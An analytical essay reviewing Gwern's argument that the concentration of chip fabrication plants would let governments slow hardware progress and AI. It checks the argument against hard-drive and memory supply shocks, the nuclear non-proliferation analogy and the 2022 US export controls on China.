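# Gwern's "Slowing Moore's Law": chip factories as a weak point in hardware progress

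## Gwern's case that chip factories are a weak point

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that governments could deliberately slow the improvement of computer hardware, and with it some kinds of artificial intelligence, because the newest chips come from a small number of extremely expensive factories. The essay first appeared in March 2012, and Gwern has revised it several times since.

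Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, doubles at regular intervals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the original form as a prediction that the number of components on an integrated circuit would double every year from 1965 to 1975, which it did. Later versions concerned other quantities, such as switching speed or the memory on one chip, and usually allowed slightly longer for each doubling. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, shows transistor density rising more than 30 million-fold over 50 years. It gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, but a rise that large implies one closer to two years. Gwern uses the term loosely to mean the fall in the price of computing that accompanied this doubling.

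Chips are made in semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs. A fab builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in a long series of steps inside rooms almost free of dust. The industry names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), originally the size of the smallest feature the process could produce, so a 22nm process is newer and finer than a 130nm one. Many well-known chip companies own no fabs. AMD and ARM, for example, design chips and leave the manufacturing to companies such as TSMC in Taiwan.

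Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed working copy of a particular brain on a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require the copy to match the brain's internal chain of causes and effects at some chosen level of biological detail, not just its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory or report that there was none.

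Gwern defends four claims, each leading to the next:

1. Changes in the pace of Moore's law affect which kinds of software people can create, AI in particular.
2. The chip industry is physically very concentrated.
3. Its plants are vulnerable to states, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. States could therefore steer Moore's law by acting on the plants.

### The premise about AI

In 2012 Gwern saw two main routes to machines with human abilities or better, brain emulation and AI built from scratch ("de novo" artificial general intelligence). Gwern considered emulation fairly straightforward engineering that would need enormous computing power, between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ arithmetic operations a second, depending on how much biology the emulation had to include. The low figure is for a model of whole populations of neurons, and the high figure is for one that follows the random behaviour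 of single molecules. On the trends of the time, supercomputers would reach the low figure in 2019 and the high figure in 2111. AI built from scratch might need just as much computing if it turned out as inefficient as a brain, or far less if somebody found algorithms that evolution had not produced.

So fast hardware favours emulation, and mathematical insight favours AI from scratch. Slowing hardware would make emulations less likely to arrive first, while slowing software would make them more likely to. Slowing both might delay emulations and AI from scratch without changing which comes first. The delay from a hardware slowdown depends heavily on where in that enormous range the real requirement lies. If progress had dropped to half speed in 2012, reaching the low figure would have taken 14 years instead of seven, and reaching the high one would have taken 198 years instead of 99.

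The assumption that emulation is limited mainly by processing power is shaky. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers using large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with simplified biology. They find that the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, and they regard the shortage of data as more fundamental. Nobody can yet record the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and datasets that give both the wiring and the activity of the same brain are exceptionally rare. A reader put a cruder version of this objection to Gwern (2013) in the thread *Slowing Moore's Law* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, saying that the essay had conflated the computing needed to emulate a brain with the imaging needed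 to scan one. Fabs also make memory, so slower chip progress would still hold emulation back, but probably by less than Gwern supposed. The other half of the premise, that AI from scratch would depend mainly on insight, has also looked weaker since deep learning came to dominate the field.

Gwern's essay spends one sentence on why anyone would want emulations to come second, saying that people often regard them as untrustworthy and dangerous. Carl Shulman (2010) makes the fuller argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An emulation is software, so its owner can copy it cheaply, and the copies could replace human labour in almost every part of the economy. Shulman expects evolutionary pressure among the copies to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would be capable and well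 coordinated, which could raise the risk of their overriding human values. When Hacker News readers asked for a rationale, Gwern quoted a passage on the economics, in which fast-running copies soon outnumber people, the economy doubles every few weeks or less, and wages for most jobs fall below what a human needs to live.

Not everyone who took these dangers seriously wanted to delay emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that a world of emulations would not be a stable end state but might help people build safe AI. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists conditions under which promoting emulation is the better choice, including pessimism about whether humans can work out how to control advanced AI. Gwern calls the desirability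 of uploads contentious.

### The economics of fabs

Gwern put most of his work into the second claim, about concentration, which does not depend on any of this. It starts from Rock's law, also known as Moore's second law, under which the cost of a leading-edge fab, or of the tools inside it, doubles every few years. The versions Gwern quotes differ slightly. The investor Steve Jurvetson wrote in 2004 that the cost of a fab was doubling every three years. A 2003 article by Ross credits Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, with saying that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled every four years.

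Gwern cites fab prices of about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007, $5 billion in 2010, and more than $9.3 billion for TSMC's Fab 15 in 2012. These are different plants belonging to different companies, so any growth rate drawn from them is rough. The price hardly rose between 1998 and 2004. Ross noted at the time that, under Rock's law, a fab should have cost $10 billion by 2003, but the real figure was $2 billion, even though fabs had become more productive. After 2004 the figures double about every three and a half years, close to what the law predicts. Gwern comments that Ross did not foresee this explosion in prices.

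Wages account for only a small share of that money. In 2009 a single lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto the wafer, cost about $40 million. Brown and Linden, whose 2005 history of the industry Gwern quotes at length, put labour at 16 percent of costs in older American fabs and under 10 percent in newer ones. Low wages therefore give a country little advantage in making chips, and moving fabs there does not make the fabs affordable to more companies. For scale, Gwern compares a planned TSMC fab, projected to cost more than $26 billion, with the Manhattan Project, which cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

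As the price of a fab rose, companies dropped out. Gwern reproduces a 2012 count by Benini of 20 manufacturers at the 130nm process and 5 at 22/20nm. Around that time, Intel thought a company needed roughly $9 billion in annual revenue to keep building new fabs. GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer that grew out of AMD's old factories, had revenue of $3.5 billion in 2010 and was building a plant in New York whose first stage cost more than $4.6 billion. New York State reportedly supplied about $1 billion of that.

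Gwern describes the resulting industry as a bow tie. On one side are the many skills, materials, tools and designs that go into making chips, on the other are the countless products that use them, and the fabs are the knot in the middle that everything passes through. The image comes from biology, where a vast number of chemical processes in the cell run through one molecule, ATP. Gwern finds the same shape in the Internet, where traffic of every kind uses the TCP/IP protocols. A regulator can influence an industry with this shape by acting on the fabs, whereas in a spread-out network it would have to act on a large share of the nodes before anything changed.

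Gwern accepts that if fabs keep getting more expensive, Moore's law may stop without government action. He cites a model by Rupp and Selberherr (2011), in which transistor counts keep rising at the old rate until the cost of a fab reaches a fixed share of world economic output. From then on, spending on a fab can grow only as fast as the world economy, and chips improve more slowly. The first signs of a slowdown appear in 2015 if the ceiling is 0.01 percent of output, and around 2025 if it is 0.03 percent. World output was then about $70 trillion, which makes the lower ceiling about $7 billion, and Fab 15 had already cost more than that. The higher ceiling looks like the better guess, but the predicted date is very sensitive to the ceiling, and nobody knew its true value.

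### Why smaller plants would not get round a restriction

Gwern argues that big chip plants have such a large advantage over small ones that production would not scatter into many small plants beyond governments' reach if governments put pressure on the big ones. The advantage comes partly from economies of scale, since a company has to spread the cost of a multi-billion-dollar plant over an enormous number of chips. It also comes from the experience curve, the regular fall in a product's unit cost as the total quantity ever made grows. Gwern cites work by Nagy and colleagues (2013) that found the curve in about 60 products and technologies.

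The curve usually gives the cost of the xth unit as c₁x⁻ᵇ, where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the makers learn. Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same percentage. Suppose the cut is 20%, and ten small plants split the output of one large plant equally without sharing what they learn. Each small plant has a tenth of the large plant's experience, so its chips cost about twice as much, even before counting the cost of ten sets of machines.

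Quality also improves with production volume. Gwern's example, from George Dyson's history *Turing's Cathedral*, is the IAS machine, an early and much-copied computer of the 1940s. More than half of its 3,474 vacuum tubes were 6J6s, a cheap mass-market type. The choice was controversial, and IBM was then setting up a plant to make computer-grade tubes at much higher cost. But Julian Bigelow, an engineer on the project, recalled learning that premium tubes sold for their long life often had more structural failures than ordinary tubes from larger production runs.

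Forced decentralisation would raise prices and slow development, which in Gwern's words is "exactly as intended". Secret production would also be difficult. Illegal drugs come from small workshops that use processes about a century old, and counterfeit electronics mostly come from ordinary factories running an extra shift. By contrast, a leading-edge fab is one of the largest construction projects in the world, and its demand for power and water would make it hard to hide. Gwern also quotes Lieberman, who warned in 2003 that building its own next-generation fab would be expensive even for the US Department of Defense, and that the fab would be useless after a generation or two of chips if the best design and manufacturing had moved to China.

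These arguments are persuasive for small fabs and secret ones. They are weaker for a large country that stays out of the agreement and builds full-sized plants openly, and Gwern thought China was unlikely ever to join.

### How a slowdown would work, and the limits of the case

Gwern distinguishes two ways to stop Moore's law. The first is to end research. Manufacturers would find some further savings in their existing processes, but prices would soon level off, and little would improve without new discoveries. The second is to end large-scale production while research continues. The research would then have little practical use, because manufacturers could make chips only in small batches, and each advance would add complexity and make the next batch more expensive. Ending production is much harsher than ending research, because it takes away what people already have instead of only freezing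 the state of the art.

Governments would not need to go so far. They could withdraw subsidies from hardware research, regulate it, or penalise it, with penalties that Gwern says could range from financial to military. Gwern thinks the decades-long record of Moore's law is weak evidence that progress would withstand such efforts. Nobody had seriously tried to slow chips down in that time, governments had paid for much of the research, and the main chipmaking countries had seen no major war on their soil. Gwern cites accidents at hard-drive and memory-chip plants as evidence that interruptions have lasting effects.

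Berglas had already proposed a moratorium on faster computers, arguing that a small team of clever programmers could work anywhere, but nobody can make powerful chips in a garage. Gwern came across Berglas's proposal only after writing the essay, and notes that Berglas no longer believes hardware restrictions could work.

Gwern concludes that private violence would be futile, since at best it would delay the industry by some years while companies rebuilt elsewhere. It would also be foolish, because terrorism has rarely achieved its aims and the people most willing to use it have generally made the worst errors of reasoning.

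Gwern also does not recommend that governments act. Slowing hardware would probably keep the price of computing from falling below a certain level, which would hurt poorer countries and makers of cheap devices most, and many businesses had planned on chips continuing to improve. The harm to people could be large: "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills." Justifying the delay would require a very solid argument that it was worthwhile, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". Gwern assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has made that case, and asks only whether slowing hardware is feasible.

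### Reception

Many readers missed these limits. The essay was posted on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, as *How would you stop Moore's Law*, and some of the first commenters thought it advocated terrorism. One asked whether Gwern was suggesting attacks on chip plants, and added that a successful campaign seemed more likely to prevent both kinds of AI than to change which came first. Another said they would rather share the planet with uploaded minds than with people who bomb factories. Gwern had already written an essay on why terrorism fails, and had thought the point too obvious to repeat. After a reader reported that people on the site still found the piece creepy, Gwern changed the title, rewrote the summary to say at the start that terrorism would not work, expanded the introduction, and removed the text from LessWrong so that people would read the current version.

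The Hacker News discussion in October 2013 went little better. One reader complained that an 8,000-word article rested on a single sentence about the dangers of emulation, and another felt that Gwern had sabotaged the argument by declining to defend its purpose. Gwern replied that about a hundred of those words explained the source of the interest and the rest dealt with the economics of fabs. An Intel shareholder worried about unlikely disasters could have written nearly the same essay. "I care very little for the 'why'", Gwern wrote, but found the "how" completely fascinating once the question of fabs' vulnerability had come up. Gwern blamed part of the hostility on the site's moderators. They had replaced a title chosen to highlight the material on fabs with the essay's own title, whose subtitle then began with "Why You Might Want To".

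## Does damage to factories slow progress for long?

Gwern thinks damage to a few big plants can push a whole technology off its trend for years. The makers lose production, and with it the experience that would have lowered their costs. They may also lack the money to rebuild. TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion, not much more than the price of its Fab 15. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern is unsure whether a contract chipmaker could survive losing one or two fabs.

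A LessWrong commenter, "see", disagreed, arguing that research continues while owners repair their plants, so prices should return to the old trend once supply recovers. The size of today's companies doesn't matter either, because a new investor cares only about what the next fab will earn, not about money lost in a destroyed one. One disaster might bankrupt a firm, but only shocks frequent enough to lower the expected return would hold back the industry. For example, an investor who sees a one-in-ten chance each year of losing a plant needs roughly ten percentage points more annual return before building it.

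The two sides had a test case in front of them, and both made predictions about it.

### The Thailand floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of a hard drive industry that, by Gwern's estimate, had a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity. Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) reported that shipments fell 29 percent in the last three months of 2011, while the average price of a drive rose from $51 to $66. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, and others stayed shut until about March 2012. Shipments recovered by September 2012.

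Gwern measured the damage against Kryder's law, the hard-drive counterpart of Moore's law. The name comes from a 2005 *Scientific American* article about Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. According to The Register (2014), the original version was that the density of data on a disk would more than double every two years. Gwern uses a faster version based on price, in which the cost of a gigabyte halves every 12 months.

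In March 2011 Gwern paid $51 for a 1.5TB drive, one of the cheapest available, or about 29GB per dollar. If prices had halved over the next year, as the trend implied, a dollar would have bought 59GB by March 2012. The cheapest drive Gwern could find then was a 2TB model at $120, or 17GB per dollar, so storage cost 3.5 times what the trend implied. Since 3.5 is about 2 to the power of 1.8, prices were about 1.8 halvings, or 1.8 years, behind the trend, which Gwern rounds to two years.

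The assumed fall in prices of 50 percent a year was too steep. Byrne (2015), in *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, gives a fall of about 35 percent a year for 2003–2010. On that trend, a dollar should have bought about 45GB in March 2012, and drives cost 2.7 times what they should have. This makes the setback slightly longer, at 2.3 years, because slower-falling prices take longer to close a given gap. So Gwern's two years is a fair estimate of how far behind prices were in March 2012, but that was only five months after the floods, in the middle of an acute shortage.

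The price trend afterwards matters more. After a one-off delay, prices resume falling at the old rate from a higher starting point, and the technology stays a fixed number of years behind, whereas if progress itself has slowed, the gap keeps widening. Gwern's forecasts assumed a one-off delay. They started from August 2012, when a 3TB drive cost $150, or 20GB per dollar, and projected that the price per gigabyte would halve every year, as it had before.

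| Date | Forecast (GB per dollar) | Actual (GB per dollar) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.55 | 22.34 | 1.2 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.25 | 1.7 |
| March 2014 | 53.57 | 30 | 1.8 |
| August 2014 | 78.95 | 33 | 2.4 |

The forecasts were further off each time. Between August 2012 and August 2014, storage per dollar grew at a rate that would double it in nearly three years, and some of that growth was recovery from the shortage.

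The commenter's prediction also failed. "See" had found no particular reason to expect 2013 prices to be above the 1990–2010 trend once the plants were working again and the market had adjusted, but in August 2013 the cheapest storage still cost more than in March 2011. For Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, the cost per gigabyte did not return to its September 2011 level until September 2013, although industry pundits had expected a recovery within three to 12 months.

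Higher drive prices hurt some buyers more than others. Byrne reports that drive prices rose 63 percent in 2012, but his index for large storage systems, which contain several drives along with other equipment, fell 20 percent that year. It had fallen 23 percent the year before.

### Why hard drives stayed off the trend

Disk technology had begun to improve more slowly before the floods of late 2011, which suggests that the floods did not cause the slowdown. Byrne estimates that density grew 30 percent a year from 2003 to 2010 and roughly 10 percent a year after that. In a talk described in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), Georg Lauhoff and Sassan Shahidi of IBM similarly found that growth dropped to about 11 percent a year around 2010. Denser disks had produced about three-quarters of the earlier fall in cost per byte, so slower growth in density was bound to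 slow the fall in prices.

The industry was approaching the limits of its recording method. The planned replacement, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), briefly heats a tiny spot on the disk so that the drive can write smaller bits. The Register reports storage researcher David Rosenthal's view that the difficult move to HAMR had already slowed price falls by 2010, and that the floods reinforced the slowdown. Seagate began shipping HAMR drives in quantity only in early 2025, 14 years after a laboratory demonstration.

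Prices long after the floods support this explanation. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by about 26 percent a year between January 2009 and January 2011, and by about 14 percent a year between January 2015 and January 2017. *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* continues the series, from $0.033 in 2017 to $0.0144 in November 2022, or about 15 percent a year. The floods are unlikely to have still been slowing the decline in 2022, ten years after the plants reopened.

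Gwern suspected that mergers had contributed by reducing competition. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, describe how the industry shrank from a dozen global drive makers to three in 20 years. But the last big round of mergers was announced months before the floods, so the floods did not cause it. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation*, date the announcement of Western Digital's purchase of Hitachi's drive business to 7 March 2011 and Seagate's purchase of Samsung's to 19 April. They also find that all three surviving makers went on to spend a larger share of revenue on research. They are cautious about crediting the mergers, since Western Digital's share was already rising before its merger, but the figures do not fit the idea that the survivors stopped trying to innovate.

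Market power may still have kept prices up. Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi (2016), in *Market Concentration and Risk-Prevention Incentives*, observe that after the floods the average drive sold for more than before, while shipments settled at a lower level. A change in demand would have moved prices and shipments in the same direction. They infer that the floods triggered a de facto cartel, though they say proving it would take more detailed data.

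The paper's own model allows an explanation without collusion, because mergers alone can raise prices. When n identical makers each choose how much to produce, the price exceeds the cost of a drive by (α − c)/(n + 1), where c is that cost and α is the price at which nobody would buy. A cartel acts as a single maker, so its margin is half of α − c. Merging five makers into three that still compete raises the margin from a sixth to a quarter of α − c and cuts output by a tenth. The paper also uses the price per drive, which goes up when customers switch to bigger drives even if a gigabyte is getting cheaper.

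Gwern anticipated the objection that hard drives were a special case. The research firm iSuppli had blamed the slow recovery on long-term contracts and consolidation, and Gwern replied that the chip industry has long-term contracts and dominant firms too. Nobody, least of all an outsider, can know in advance which quirk of an industry will make a disruption worse. This reasonably defends using the two-year price shock as evidence about chips, but not the slower progress that followed, most of which probably would have happened without the flood.

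Storage prices can also lose years of progress without any damage to factories. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, reports that a 20TB drive cost $249.99 in November 2024 and was on sale for $549.99 at the same shop two years later. That is a drop from 80GB per dollar to 36, close to the 33 that Gwern recorded in August 2014. This is only one product, but Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that prices doubled for both hard drives and solid-state drives, and attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres.

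### Memory chips and later shocks

Gwern's other main examples involve chips. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Estimates of the lost share range from 60 to over 90 percent. Speculators bought up chips, and within four weeks the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Gwern points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 as a sign of lasting effects.

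Jim Handy, an analyst whom Gwern quotes, instead says that a mild shortage was already developing and the fire made it severe. The industry identified plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week, yet the shortage lasted until the end of 1995, which Handy attributes to other factors. The price jump is still good evidence that a small supplier can cause a panic, but we can infer little about the fire's effects from the four-year plateau.

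In December 2010 a drop in voltage interrupted power at a Toshiba flash-memory fab for 0.07 seconds. A wafer can spend eight to 12 weeks in production, and an interruption often ruins the wafers in the machines at that moment, so a plant can lose far more output than the length of the outage suggests. Toshiba resumed full operation in two days but warned that shipments could fall by as much as 20 percent through February. *Slowing Moore's Law* presents this as a 20 percent cut in the quarter's production. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article in Gwern's notes, the figure was an upper estimate, equal to about 7.5 percent of world shipments over the period. Michael Yang of iSuppli said "The impact for the year is nothing", while another analyst expected a loss of 3 to 5 percent of 2011 supply.

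Gwern later added the example of a 13-minute power cut at a Toshiba and Western Digital fab in June 2019, which reduced the world's flash-memory output that quarter by an estimated 16 percent. A loss that large matters to customers, but it is a loss of stock and leaves the machines and the engineers' knowledge mostly intact.

A fire does more damage. In March 2021 one broke out at a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan, when carmakers were already short of chips. Renesas restored production to its earlier level by late June, a little over three months later. The plant made older kinds of chip, and the fire destroyed only some of its equipment. Rebuilding a leading-edge fab from scratch would take years, and no company has had to replace one after an attack or disaster.

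A more recent shock hit a supplier when Iranian missiles struck Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex in March 2026. According to Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, Qatar supplies a third of the world's helium, which fills high-capacity hard drives and is also used in chipmaking. Drive prices had more than doubled by November, but the strike cannot explain most of the increase. Tom's Hardware had found an average rise of 46 percent measured from September 2025, well before the war reached Qatar's helium plants, and linked it to the AI building boom. Because both causes were acting at once, nobody can tell from drive prices how long recovery from the helium shock takes.

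### Will anyone pay for the next fab?

Rising fab costs might also stall the industry even if no fabs were damaged. Gwern thought the cost of a leading fab could pass $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s if the trend of 2012 continued, and suspected that nobody would spend that much, "because it will be bad business". The analyst Len Jelinek predicted that from 2014 the tools for circuits of 20nm and below would cost more than companies could recover, and that Moore's law would stop driving volume production.

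Costs have risen much more slowly than Gwern feared. In 2017, the head of GlobalFoundries estimated that a 7nm fab would cost $10–12 billion and a 5nm fab $14–18 billion. Gwern's latest figure is more than $32 billion, for the "1nm" process that TSMC plans for 2028. Fab 15 cost $9.3 billion in 2012, so costs would have doubled about every nine years. If they had kept doubling every three and a half years, as they did after 2004, the 2028 plant would cost about $220 billion. The $165 billion plan for Arizona that TSMC announced in March 2025 covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

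Of the five companies in Benini's count at 22/20nm, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes the large majority of them. Losing one company's plants would therefore remove a much bigger share of leading-edge production than the Thai floods removed from hard drive production, and the other two companies could not quickly replace the lost output.

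On LessWrong, a commenter called Dmytry rejected the idea that a few billion dollars was a lot for a fab. Dmytry argued that many buyers would pay ten times the current price for electronics if they had no cheaper choice, and that incomes are so unequal that the luxury market alone could support the industry and its progress. In Dmytry's view, a tenfold price rise would only undo about five years of Moore's law.

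Gwern replied that operators of large data centres already worried about costs as modest as electricity, so a tenfold rise in processor prices would be catastrophic for them. Intel's most expensive processor on the retail site Newegg cost $1,050, which suggested that few people would pay more. Dmytry answered that competition from cheaper chips held that price down, and that a large electricity bill makes processor prices matter less. The second point is arithmetically correct. If processors account for a tenth of a data centre's costs, a tenfold rise in their price increases the total by 90%.

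Events have supported Dmytry's view, at least for business customers. Nvidia sells AI chips for tens of thousands of dollars each. Heise's *WD and Seagate confirm* reports that the two largest hard-drive makers had sold all or nearly all of their 2026 output, much of it to the companies that run the biggest data centres. *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 some of Seagate's customers were trying to secure drives for 2029. Households are less willing to pay. Kretzschmar, who usually replaces a drive or two every November, was considering cutting his home system from ten drives to five.

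This willingness to pay strengthens the view that investors would replace a destroyed fab, but they might not do it quickly. Memory makers had held back from building new plants after a glut earlier in the decade, and they could not expand in time when AI demand arrived. Earlier, Intel stopped work on its Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after spending about $1 billion, and did not bring the plant into operation until 2020.

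Moore's law has slowed without anyone attacking or restricting fabs for that purpose. Intel began volume production at 14nm in 2014 and planned to reach 10nm in 2016, but didn't produce it in volume until 2019. TSMC moved from 7nm in 2018 to 5nm in 2020, 3nm at the end of 2022 and 2nm at the end of 2025, so its steps have lengthened from two years to three. Recent steps have also increased transistor density less than earlier ones did. The timing fits the later date from Rupp and Selberherr's model, around 2025, but the cause may not, since much of Intel's delay came from trouble getting the new process to work rather than from the cost of fabs.

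## Would governments restrict chips, and could they make it work?

### The nuclear comparison

Gwern's main precedent for a successful slowdown is nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1964. Today nine do, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that chips should be even easier to hold back, because a country that defied a limit would have to keep improving on the best chips in existence to continue Moore's law, not just copy an old design.

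Gwern illustrates this with North Korea. Suppose it starts with a 50-kiloton bomb and doubles the yield every 18 months. After ten doublings, or 15 years, it would be testing a 51-megaton weapon, about as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded. In reality, new nuclear states' bombs have been fairly crude. Gwern attributes this partly to tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up through practice and cannot get from documents.

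"See", the LessWrong commenter who doubted that damage to fabs would have lasting effects, called nuclear non-proliferation a very bad analogy for limits on chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they gained by keeping everyone else out, and they were strong enough to enforce the bargain. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb already had American protection. A chip limit would hurt every country that signed it, including those that only buy computers. "See" expected that the main chipmaking countries would never agree to one, and that China would carry on regardless if they did. The United States could not simply coerce its allies either, because Taiwan might prefer China's protection if pushed too hard, and no government would risk nuclear war to stop Moore's law.

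Gwern replied that everyone had once been equally sure nuclear proliferation was unstoppable. Gwern also thought countries had less to gain from a fab than from a bomb, because chips are sold around the world and the buyers get most of the benefit. That gives a chipmaking country less reason to cheat, but it also supports the argument from "see", because all the buyers would lose from a limit.

Gwern showed that leading powers can hold back a country that is behind, while "see" doubted that they would restrain themselves. The nuclear record supports both claims. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons, but the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Gwern's examples of states abandoning a technology, Ming China's ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan's firearms, don't settle whether leading powers would restrain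 themselves, because neither state had a close rival using the same technology against it.

### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern is pessimistic about the politics too. In the late 1940s, only the United States had the bomb, and it expected the Soviet Union to build one within years. Some Americans proposed a first strike, an ultimatum or a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons, but the US government chose an arms race. The case for drastic action was much clearer then than it is for chips, so Gwern predicts with "~100% confidence" that no state will ever launch a conventional military attack on chip factories to delay AI.

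The prediction has held so far, but it does not rule out sabotage, or the destruction of fabs in a war fought for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan. People who have since discussed using force against AI projects have mostly focused on data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on large AI training runs should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to dominance.

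Gwern gives five reasons why China would probably refuse to join a limit on chips:

- The government's main mandate is economic growth.
- Chip companies would be rich and well connected enough to defeat an agreement.
- Beijing sees international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it.
- It feels entitled to do whatever the West did while developing.
- Chinese people may be more comfortable with the idea of robots.

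The last of these is the weakest, because Gwern calls it speculative and supports it with writing about Japan. The first two apply to the United States almost as well. Gwern expected several of these attitudes to soften before 2040, but still thought Chinese participation a remote possibility. A country that refused to take part could also protect its chip factories. Gwern estimates that putting one underground might add only 25 percent to its cost, though making it withstand bunker-busting bombs could add more than 500 percent.

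Anthony Berglas, who had proposed banning faster chips before Gwern wrote, also relied on a nuclear comparison. Building a crude bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has enough plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments control those materials. Berglas thought they could control AI in the same way, by restricting chips. He later dropped the idea, telling the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that nobody could prevent the creation of human-level AI.

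### The American controls of 2022

Governments did eventually restrict chips, but their aim was to hold back a rival. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or require a licence for it, to limit China's access to advanced computing. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI. The rules also covered American tools bound for Chinese fabs that made processors at 16nm or below, or the denser kinds of memory. American citizens and residents needed permission to help those fabs, and some Chinese toolmakers took American staff off their projects almost immediately.

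The controls depend on the concentration that Gwern described. Nearly every advanced fab uses American equipment, and Washington claims the right to license chips made with it anywhere, so TSMC had to comply as well. But the supply chain is narrowest one step before the fabs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, at around $250 million each. In 2018, Washington began pressing the Dutch government to block their sale to China, and ASML told Reuters for *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that no customer there had ever received one.

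In a comment written days after the rules came out, Gwern feared that Chinese chipmaking would collapse as each bankrupt company brought down others that depended on it. The engineers would scatter, and rebuilding the industry years later would be almost like starting again. But Gwern doubted that the United States had a long-term plan. Past embargoes, such as China's on rare earths and Russia's on gas, had worked very well at first but were "one-shot weapons", because the victims found other suppliers. Gwern also thought the controls gave China less reason to leave TSMC's fabs intact.

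A month later, Gwern judged that the embargo was holding. ASML and TSMC were enforcing it, and Chinese companies were designing slower chips to stay within the limits. The chip designer Biren had cut a third of its staff. Beijing didn't seem to be planning a large rescue, which surprised Gwern, who speculated about why Xi Jinping might accept defeat in chips. In December, after Reuters reported that China was preparing a $143 billion support package, Gwern added a note saying that the industry didn't deserve to survive if it couldn't do so with that much money.

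Gwern leaned towards seeing all this as good because it would slow AI development in China, where Gwern thought developers gave safety even less attention than those elsewhere. But the harm to peace and human welfare could be enormous.

### What happened to Chinese chipmaking

The collapse did not happen. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two-thirds more than in the same quarter of 2022, just before the controls. SMIC credited demand for AI-related products such as memory and controller chips. Many of these don't need an advanced process, so the figure shows that the company is healthy but gives little indication of how far it has caught up.

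Comparing the chips themselves gives a better measure of SMIC's lag. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip made on SMIC's most advanced process, and compared it with one made on TSMC's N6. The two processes have about the same transistor density. SMIC reaches this density with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. TSMC brought N6 into volume production in 2020, and the Kirin 9030 reached shops in late 2025, so on this measure SMIC is about five years behind.

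The gap is larger in use. One of Apple's low-power cores uses 1 watt and does 20 percent more integer arithmetic than the Kirin's fastest core, which uses 4.5 watts. That is more than five times as much work for the same energy, though some of the difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's process. The clearest sign of what the restrictions did may be that Huawei's phones now use a worse process than they did in 2020. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5nm process that year, before earlier American rules cut it off. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that SMIC's newest process is still significantly less dense than commercial 5nm ones.

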